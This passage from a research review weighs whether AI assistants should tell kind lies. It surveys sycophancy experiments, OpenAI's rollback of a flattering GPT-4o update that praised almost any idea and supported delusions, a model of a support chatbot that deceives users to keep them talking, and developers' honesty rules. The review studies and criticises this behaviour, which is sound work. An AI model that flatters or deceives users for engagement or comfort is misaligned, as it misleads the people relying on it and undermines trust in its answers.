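The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were after a flattering reply than after a critical one, with 95% confidence intervals. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

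| Rating | Study 2a (vignette) | Study 2b (vignette) | Study 3 (live chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
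| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

Participants thus gave higher ratings to replies that left them less willing to apologise or change. When they drafted a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

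These experiments compared agreement with condemnation, much as Study 1 in section 2 compared a kind lie with a selfish truth. Participants may have disliked a chatbot that called their conduct unacceptable after hearing only one side, and they might have rated a tactful critic higher than either version. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that participants often took neutral replies as agreement.

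The live chat also can't show that flattery led people to the wrong conclusion, because nobody knew who had been at fault. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so the agreeable chatbot must sometimes have been right and the critical one wrong. The vignettes are better evidence of harm, since outside readers had already blamed the person the chatbot defended. In none of the experiments did the researchers check whether participants later apologised in real life.

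In Study 2b, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more, especially morally (by 1.09 points), but the label didn't detectably change how the reply affected their view of the dispute. This comes closest to the comparison of human and AI liars that was missing in section 7, but it doesn't test how people judge a lie, because participants didn't know that the reply was flattery.

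Many participants didn't suspect flattery. According to the 2025 version of the article, participants described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. Users who don't notice this omission have no reason to lower their rating, even though the omission may be why they feel less need to apologise.

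### Choosing between chatbots

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people each briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, well above the third expected by chance.

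People who chose the flattering chatbot were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often called their choice the most objective.

By contrast, most of Cantarero and Białek's participants wanted an honest critic for themselves. The studies differed in subject, since a badly cooked dish is less personal than a failing friendship, and a neutral chatbot isn't the same as a frank critic. Cantarero and Białek's participants had also read which critics lied, while participants in the chatbot study knew only how each conversation had felt.

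Ibrahim and her co-authors also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations with one kind of chatbot. They chose topics where the user had done something unwise or was considering it. Users of the agreeable chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt more understood than users of the neutral one, but they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

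This result partly answers the objection that Cheng and colleagues compared flattery only with condemnation. However, the drop was small, and the measure of satisfaction was exploratory. Participants also didn't spend less time with other people.

People don't always prefer more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 people make ten decisions each, some after talking to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT and some after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The share of arguments that supported the user's leaning was 62% with the first chatbot and 77% with the second. Participants didn't know the chatbots differed, yet they rated the more flattering one slightly less useful (by 0.07 points) and less enjoyable (by 0.03). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance.

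Even the first version was fairly sycophantic, so people may like some agreement without wanting more and more of it. Many of the decisions also involved money, and some had a correct answer, so participants needed good information more than reassurance, as in the Rely-or-Verify game in section 3.

The same experiment shows that a sycophantic chatbot can still help. After talking to the ChatGPT-like version, people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than among people who hadn't used a chatbot. They also answered questions with a correct solution more accurately. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The more flattering version had no reliable effect in either direction, so the extra flattery apparently cancelled the benefit.

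### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

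Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later described this as "the wrong call."

VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user objected that the model called people brilliant and even divine, and wrote, "That's not refinement. That's manipulation." Bok had predicted that people would react this way to lies about important matters.

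In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's account doesn't show that anyone who liked the flattery changed their mind once they recognised it. The people who liked the update in testing and those who complained after the release may have been different people. OpenAI published no figures for either group, and people who complain in public are rarely typical users. The wider release may also have made the flattery easier to spot and less welcome, because users could compare notes and learn that the chatbot called other people brilliant too.

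People easily recognise extreme flattery, at least when they have a reason to look for it. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones. But those participants were asked about uncritical agreement and fawning. Users may never complain about milder flattery from a chatbot they haven't been asked to assess.

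### Warning users about flattery

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that has so far come closest to disclosing a lie. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat throughout, warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." Others saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

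The table shows how these participants' ratings differed from those of people who saw no banner, in standard deviations:

| Rating | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its ability | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Wish to use it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not reliable) | −0.09 (not reliable) |
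| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not reliable) | −0.01 (not reliable) |

The warnings made people a little more wary of the chatbot but had no detectable effect on their view of the conflict. A third banner, which said only that the chatbot was an AI, had no detectable effect on anything.

The researchers conclude that warnings don't reduce the influence of flattery, but their data don't support so strong a conclusion. They had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter, and in three of the four comparisons in the last two rows, the confidence interval includes improvements larger than that.

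Trust fell far less here than moral ratings did after the paternalistic lies in section 4. One reason may be that the banner only warned participants that the chatbot might flatter people. It didn't tell them that the chatbot had just flattered them or show them a frank reply for comparison. Bob could know that chatbots flatter people and still think his slides deserved the praise. The warnings also didn't change how understood participants felt, and participants may have valued feeling understood even while doubting the chatbot's judgment.

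The scale for moral trust combined truthfulness with goodwill, so we can't tell which of section 3's two kinds of trust fell.

### An economic model of support chatbots

In *Sweet Little Lies* (August 2026), Pahuja, Guo and Syed used a mathematical model of an emotional-support chatbot to argue that a company could mislead its users without making them worse off. The chatbot in their model does the reverse of flattery by telling people who are fine that they need support. This keeps them talking, which is the only thing the chatbot's side gains from.

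A user needs support with probability *p*. The chatbot knows whether they do, but the user knows only *p*. Continuing the conversation is worth 1 − *x* to a user who needs support, and leaving is worth *x* to a user who doesn't. The wrong choice is worth nothing. A user who wants the best average result therefore continues if the chance of needing support is at least *x*. The researchers focus on cases where *p* is below *x*, so users would leave if the chatbot told them nothing.

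The chatbot tells everyone who needs support that they need it. It also says this to a share *t* of those who are fine. By Bayes' rule, a user who gets the message continues if

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*t*) ≥ *x*.

The largest share that satisfies this condition is

*t* = *p*(1 − *x*) / ((1 − *p*)*x*).

Suppose that 30 of 100 users need support and *x* is 0.5. Then *t* is 3/7, so the chatbot can lie to 30 of the 70 users who are fine. Sixty people now hear that they need support, half of them correctly, which is just enough to persuade them all to stay. The researchers' payoffs give these totals:

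| What the chatbot does | Users who continue | Users' total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 35 |
| Tells the truth | 30 | 50 |
| Lies as often as users will tolerate | 60 | 35 |

The lying chatbot keeps 60 users, and together they are exactly as well off as with a silent one. This is what Pahuja and colleagues mean when they conclude that deception raises engagement without reducing users' expected payoff. But users would do better with an honest chatbot, which the article mistakenly treats as equivalent to a silent one. Users told by an honest chatbot that they needed support would know it was true and would stay. Compared with honesty, the lies lower each user's payoff by *p*(1 − *x*) on average, or 0.15 in this example, which is the most users could have gained from the chatbot's knowledge.

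Even the comparison with silence holds only if users know how often the chatbot lies and discount its messages accordingly. If they believed everything it said, the chatbot could tell all 100 users that they needed support. They would all stay, and their total payoff would fall to 15. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants, who believed a flattering chatbot was objective, were probably closer to these trusting users than to the calculating ones in the model.

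The researchers also consider users who have some idea of their own state. If that idea is right with probability α, the chatbot has to multiply its rate of lying by (1 − α)/α to keep persuading those who feel fine. With α at 0.75, it can lie to only 10 of the 70 users who don't need support. The article says that users' payoff is again unchanged, but its own payoffs imply that fewer lies raise their total from 35 to 45.

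The model covers a single conversation and assumes that people don't mind being lied to. Pahuja and colleagues recognise that users who discover the deception may lose trust over time. The experiments in section 4 suggest a more immediate harm, since recipients were less satisfied with the same prize when they got it because of a lie.

### Liking an answer and approving of it

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, given what they believed about it. Return visits are stronger evidence of what users want, because they take time users could spend on something else. But most users don't know when a chatbot has given them a false answer because it is pleasant, so neither measure can show whether they approve of this, and collecting more data from users who don't know won't help.

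A company also cannot assume that informed users would object to flattery. Some of Levine's participants in section 5 wanted comforting lies about a death, and someone with no more presentations to give might happily accept undeserved praise. But he would click the same button as Bob, who thinks he has received an honest assessment and is about to show the slides to a client. If the company trains its chatbot on both clicks, it will treat Bob's mistake as a request for more praise.

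To measure informed approval, researchers would have to show people the truth before asking for their judgment, as Levine and Schweitzer did in their coin games. Cheng and colleagues told every participant at the end of the live chat that the chatbot was set to agree or disagree, and that its stance wasn't a real judgment of their behaviour. But by then participants had already rated their trust in the chatbot and their wish to return to it. In their 2025 version, Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, just as people lose trust in a confidant whose praise turns out to be insincere. They could have tested this directly by asking the same questions again after the explanation.

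## What honesty rules users want from AI assistants

Users who give false praise a thumbs-up usually think it is sincere, so developers have to ask them which honesty rules they would choose. Their answers depend heavily on the question. Anyone can say that an AI assistant should be honest when there is nothing to weigh against honesty, but it is much harder to say what an assistant should tell a grieving son who pastes in a medical report and asks whether his father suffered.

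### Asking the public

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking and scored the answers against a list of criteria. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

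The researchers had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The participants did not read the Spec, but their rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Agreement was especially high on fairness, objectivity, and what OpenAI calls honesty and humility, which covered expressing uncertainty and not overstepping. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

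The researchers' list of limitations suggests that they compared the answers two at a time. If so, random rankings would have agreed with the participants half the time, so 80% agreement is well above chance but far from complete. The reasoning model had also been trained on human preference data, which may have raised its agreement with the participants regardless of what was in the Spec.

We can learn little about kind lies from the high agreement on honesty. An assistant that admits it is unsure rarely hurts anyone's feelings, and OpenAI reported no question about comforting falsehoods. The company also acknowledges that participants didn't weigh principles against each other when they judged answers. A participant who ranked a warm answer first may not have known whether it was true, and the thumbs-up button has the same problem.

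*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an earlier exercise in which about 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform for public deliberation, to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave. They could also add their own. The researchers turned the results into principles and trained a model on them. The public's principles emphasised objectivity and impartiality more than Anthropic's own did. But participants could vote for one statement favouring honesty and another favouring kindness without having to choose between them.

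A better question about kind lies would specify what the user could do with the truth, how much the assistant knew about the user, and whether the user would later find out. Levine's vignettes show how much it matters what a person can do with the truth (section 5).

Nobody has yet asked AI users such questions, so the nearest evidence comes from choices between advisers, and it is mixed. Most of Cantarero and Białek's participants chose an honest critic for their own cooking, while a small majority of people who had chatted with three unlabelled chatbots wanted to continue with the agreeable one. These choices may be compatible, because the participants who chose a critic were in effect choosing a rule, while the chatbot users were choosing the conversation they had enjoyed most.

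### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It sets a higher standard of honesty than many people apply to themselves. Many people think it is fine to say they love a friend's gift when they dislike it, but Claude should not tell even white lies like this. Claude also should not mislead people with technically true statements or selective framing, so the rule covers paltering too. Honesty is supposed to work almost like one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions, though it is not formally one of them.

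The rule applies to sincere assertions. Claude can play a character or argue a side at a user's request, since neither misleads the user. Askell and her co-authors want Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic." It can keep an opinion to itself, and it can choose what to emphasise and how to put it compassionately.

They give two main reasons for going beyond ordinary human standards of honesty. As AI systems become more capable and influential, people will need to be able to trust what these systems say about the world and about themselves. Because Claude talks to so many people, a lie that seems kind in one conversation could also damage trust in all the others.

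The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that he follows a similar code. He allows false statements when everyone has agreed to them, as in the board game Diplomacy, and harmless jokes if the truth comes out within a few minutes. He adds that many good people tell white lies more freely.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules, the *Model Spec*, bans white lies, even the ones people tell "to make the other person feel better." In the company's example, a user has cheated on his girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive him. The model should sympathise, explain that it can't predict what she will do, and offer to talk about how people rebuild trust. It should not assure him that she will forgive him if he is truly sorry.

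In this report's terms, that reassurance would be a paternalistic lie about a serious matter, not a white lie. It is also easy to judge, because the user has to decide what to do next and false confidence could lead him to do too little. Levine's participants would probably reject the lie too. A harder case would be a painful truth that the user could not act on.

OpenAI's 2025 ban applied by default, but a user or a developer (a company building a product on the model) could override it with an explicit instruction. Bob could have told ChatGPT to praise his slides however good or bad they were. The praise would hardly have deceived him, since he had asked for it, but he wouldn't have learned from it whether the slides were good.

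Overrides by developers are more troubling, because the user may not know about them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer doesn't want users to know which model its product runs on, and the model complies by claiming not to be sure. OpenAI warned that misleading people in this way might break its usage policies. The 2025 rules also treated a false denial as better than revealing confidential information, though OpenAI said questions that would lead to such denials were very rare in normal use. The rules thus allowed some lies that protected a company but forbade lies that comforted a user, even though people in the money games were most forgiving of lies told for the recipient's benefit.

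In August 2026, OpenAI clarified the Spec's rules on how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). A larger revision in October, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organised the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty and transparency require the model to tell the truth about its knowledge, its actions and its doubts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

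This leaves little room for kind lies that the user hasn't asked for. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice, which suggests the ban on white lies survives in substance. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The same criticism applies to the 2025 example of the unfaithful boyfriend.

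The October revision also gives a reason for strictness that is consistent with the research on paternalistic lies. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for the user's and risks paternalism. The model may point out something the user has overlooked or might later regret, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision.

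Microsoft's rules are still a draft. Microsoft AI published the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026 and invited comments in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document concerned mainly with keeping humans in control of very capable AI. Microsoft means it to guide model development from 2027, so it is not yet a guide to how the company's current assistants treat someone who wants comfort.

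OpenAI is also inviting people to say where they disagree with its new rules. These consultations may turn up objections that the companies missed, but they can't show what typical users want, because people choose whether to respond.

### Why an assistant might need a stricter rule than a friend

A friend of ten years has some idea whether Bob wants comfort, but an assistant may have only his slides and a one-line question. If it lied to him to be kind, the lie would be close to the paternalistic end of the scale in section 1. Recipients in the coin games thought much worse of people who told paternalistic lies (section 4).

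This argument weakens as assistants learn more about their users. An assistant that remembers months of conversations may know more than Joe does about how Bob takes criticism, and OpenAI's October revision includes guidance on using such memories to understand what people want. But people are suspicious of anyone who looks into the consequences before deciding whether to be truthful, except when doing so can't lead to a harmful lie (section 5). A ban on lying might therefore reassure users. Bob could let the assistant remember that he is sensitive to criticism if he knew that this would affect only how it phrased things.

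A second reason for strictness is that users rely on an assistant's word. Joe may be pleasant company even if his compliments are worthless, but an assistant is much less useful to Bob if he has to check its answers. In the Rely-or-Verify game in section 3, participants relied on someone with a record of kind lies about as much as on a stranger, and less than on someone with a record of honesty. Kind lies might therefore keep an assistant from earning the extra trust that honesty would bring, without making users more suspicious than they were at the start.

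People may also trust an assistant on some subjects and not others. The ChatGPT users in section 7 judged it task by task. Someone who discovered that an assistant's praise for their poem was false might still believe what it said about tax. This weakens the argument from reliance, though the users in section 7 might have distrusted ChatGPT across more tasks if they had thought it was lying.

The third reason is scale. When Joe misjudges what Bob wants, he misleads one person. OpenAI said in 2025 that its systems interact with hundreds of millions of users, and a model that tends to give false reassurance would make the same mistake with everyone who asked a similar question. Users can also compare answers, as some did after the GPT-4o update, so one user's discovery of a false reassurance can reduce another's trust.

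A published rule that permitted kind lies would also make praise less informative for people who were never lied to. If Bob knew that his assistant sometimes praised bad work to spare people's feelings, he would have to discount its praise when his work was good. This seems to be the best argument from scale, but it remains a prediction. No experiment in this field has tested whether users who are told about such a policy still believe the assistant's compliments.

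Suspicion of the company is another reason not to make an exception for kind lies. A chatbot that flatters Bob may keep him as a customer, and the exception would let the company describe profitable flattery as kindness. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether false praise was meant to benefit Bob or the company, but they could more easily check whether the praise was accurate.

A strict rule could also win more trust than a model deserves. Levine and Huppert found that people thought better of a liar who had condemned all lying than of one who had admitted that lying is sometimes acceptable. Developers might gain in the same way by publishing a ban on lying that their models don't keep, since users who had read only the rule would expect the models to follow it. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and every model Conlon and Schwardmann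 tested still gave more arguments for the view the user leaned toward than against it.

### Where an exception might be justified

Dementia care is the best-known candidate for an exception to a ban on lying. On average, people who read about the robot's comforting lie to Maria approved of it (section 7), but an absolute ban would forbid it.

However, that robot was built for a particular patient whose illness was known. A general-purpose chatbot that receives the same question can't tell whether the writer has Alzheimer's disease, is newly bereaved or is testing it. If it guessed wrong, it could tell a competent widow that her husband was alive. People can approve of the lie to Maria without wanting every chatbot to decide who is too confused to be told the truth.

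An exception would be easier to defend if people who knew the patient had agreed to it, preferably including the patient early in the illness. A care home could then give the robot explicit instructions. OpenAI's 2025 rules might have permitted this as a developer's instruction, subject to the usage policies on misleading people. A model following Anthropic's standard would instead have to ask Maria about Steven, or acknowledge that she missed him, without promising that he was on his way. Whether this works as well for patients as a comforting lie is a medical question, and the evidence on such lies in dementia care is still weak (section 6).

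Another possible exception is when the truth would hurt someone and they couldn't use it. Most of Levine's participants accepted lying in this case, including those who took the recipient's position (section 5). This evidence suggests that a complete ban on kind lies is stricter than the rule most people apply to one another.

But Levine's participants knew that the truth was useless, and an AI assistant may not know this. The son who pastes in his father's medical report may want comfort, or he may be deciding whether to complain to the hospital, and he may not say which. A user who says he has just given his last ever talk might be asked to give another next month. The assistant would also have to judge how much the truth would hurt, and people tend to overestimate the harm of honest feedback. We don't know whether AI systems make the same mistake. If they do, a rule that allows lies only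 when the truth would be painful and useless would in practice allow many lies it was meant to forbid.

Some apparent exceptions don't require a lie. OpenAI's 2025 rules let a model answer "how are you" naturally, as long as the answer wouldn't make the user think it was human. They also let it invent official statistics for a satirical article, because the user doesn't expect them to be true. The unwritten rule between Levine and her husband, that he always praises her outfit when they are out, works in much the same way. Someone who tells an assistant they want a pep talk before an interview can enjoy the encouragement without mistaking it for an assessment.

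### An illustration of when lying would pay

A simple calculation shows what share of users would have to want kind lies before a policy of telling such lies did more good than harm. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any study.

Suppose that a share *p* of users would welcome the lie and gain *b* from it, compared with hearing the truth. The rest would resent it, at a cost of *r* each. Every lie also weakens users' reliance on the assistant's other answers, at a cost of *c*. The average result of lying is better than that of telling the truth if

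*pb* − (1 − *p*)*r* − *c* > 0, which means *p* > (*r* + *c*)/(*b* + *r*).

Suppose the lie produces a gain of 1 for each user who would welcome it, a harm of 2 from resentment for each user who would not, and a harm of 0.5 from lost reliance for every user. The lie then does more good than harm only if more than 2.5/3 of users, or about 83%, would welcome it, so a simple majority is not enough. If 60 of 100 users would welcome it, lying to all of them produces a gain of 60, a harm of 80 from resentment and a harm of 50 from lost reliance, for a total of −70.

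An assistant that knows its users better can lie only to those who are likely to welcome it. Suppose it divides the 100 users into two equal groups, and 45 people in the first group would welcome the lie but only 15 in the second would. Lying only to the first group produces 45 − 10 − 25 = 10, a small net benefit. But the division has to be accurate. If only 40 of the 50 people in the first group would welcome the lie, the result is 40 − 20 − 25 = −5, a net loss.

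Recipients may also resent a lie less when the liar had good grounds for expecting them to like it. Participants in section 4 gave higher moral ratings to liars who knew their preferences than to liars who had guessed. This would lower *r*, and the threshold with it:

| Assumption | *b* | *r* | *c* | Share who must welcome the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is guessing | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 83% |
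| It has some knowledge of the user | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| It knows the user well | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% |
| It is guessing, and reliance matters more | 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% |

In the last row, the damage to reliance cancels the whole benefit of the lie, so lying can't do any net good however well the assistant knows its users. This row might describe an assistant that people consult about their health or savings.

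The calculation so far assumes that users discover every lie. If they discovered only a quarter of the lies, and the harms from resentment and reduced reliance fell in proportion, the threshold in the first row would drop from 83% to 42%. The policy therefore looks best when users don't discover the lies, which counts against it. A developer that publishes its rules can't count on secrecy, because users who know that the assistant tells kind lies may doubt its other answers even if they never catch it lying. If the harm from reduced reliance stayed at 0.5 and only resentment fell, the threshold would be 67%.

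The sum also leaves out what users lose by acting on a false belief they never discover, and the view that deceiving people is wrong even if they would be grateful for it. Including either would raise the threshold.

Finally, it compares the lie with a truth told in the ordinary way, though an assistant can often tell the truth more tactfully. Suppose a tactful truth gave every user a benefit of *t*. Lying would then have to outweigh that benefit too, and the threshold would become (*r* + *c* + *t*)/(*b* + *r*). With the figures in the first row, a tactful truth worth a quarter as much as a welcome lie raises the threshold to 92%. If it is worth half as much as a welcome lie, lying isn't worthwhile even when everyone would welcome it.

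### Options short of lying

An assistant that thinks Bob's talk is weak can tell him that his results are interesting but come too late, and suggest moving them to the second slide. This is close to what observers in section 2 admired most, a truth told kindly, and it gives Bob a way to improve the talk. OpenAI's 2025 rules on sycophancy include a useful test, which is that the factual content of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases it. The assistant could word its answer differently depending on whether Bob seems nervous or confident, but it should tell him either way that the results come too late.

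A ban on lying doesn't give a model the skill to be tactful. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI removed passages on kindness and loving humanity when it cut the Spec's style guidance in October 2026, since these were more than matters of style. The new value of care partly overlaps with those passages, because it includes attending to the circumstances of the people the model's actions affect.

The assistant can also choose what to emphasise. It might spend most of its answer on the three slides Bob can improve before tomorrow and leave out his choice of topic, which he can't change. It risks paltering, though, if it praises the charts at length because they are the only good part, since Bob may conclude that the whole talk is good. Askell and colleagues allow compassionate framing but forbid selective framing that misleads, so the assistant can leave out the topic only if Bob won't come away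 thinking that he chose well.

In 2025, OpenAI treated deliberately withholding information as a lie of omission if the information would materially change the user's understanding, and ranked an open refusal above it. But recipients in section 6 preferred a comforting lie to silence, partly because an evasive answer made them worry. Someone who asks whether a lump is likely to be cancer, and is only told to see a doctor, may fear that it is. An assistant can reduce that worry by explaining why it isn't answering, for example by saying that nobody could tell from a description, if that is true.

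An AI assistant can also ask how much the user wants to know. Patients can tell a doctor that they would rather not hear survival figures, and users could set similar limits with an assistant. Asking deals with the main complaint against paternalistic lies, which is that the liar has to guess what the other person wants.

An assistant that reads Bob's slides and then asks how frank he would like it to be has already revealed that it thinks they're bad. It would do better to ask beforehand, or to offer a setting that applies to all feedback. Bob may choose frankness because it sounds more respectable and later regret it, so he should be able to change the setting easily. If he chooses encouragement, the assistant can start with what works and save the smaller faults for later, but he hasn't asked it to call a bad talk good. If he wants that too, he can say so, knowing that the praise may be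 false.
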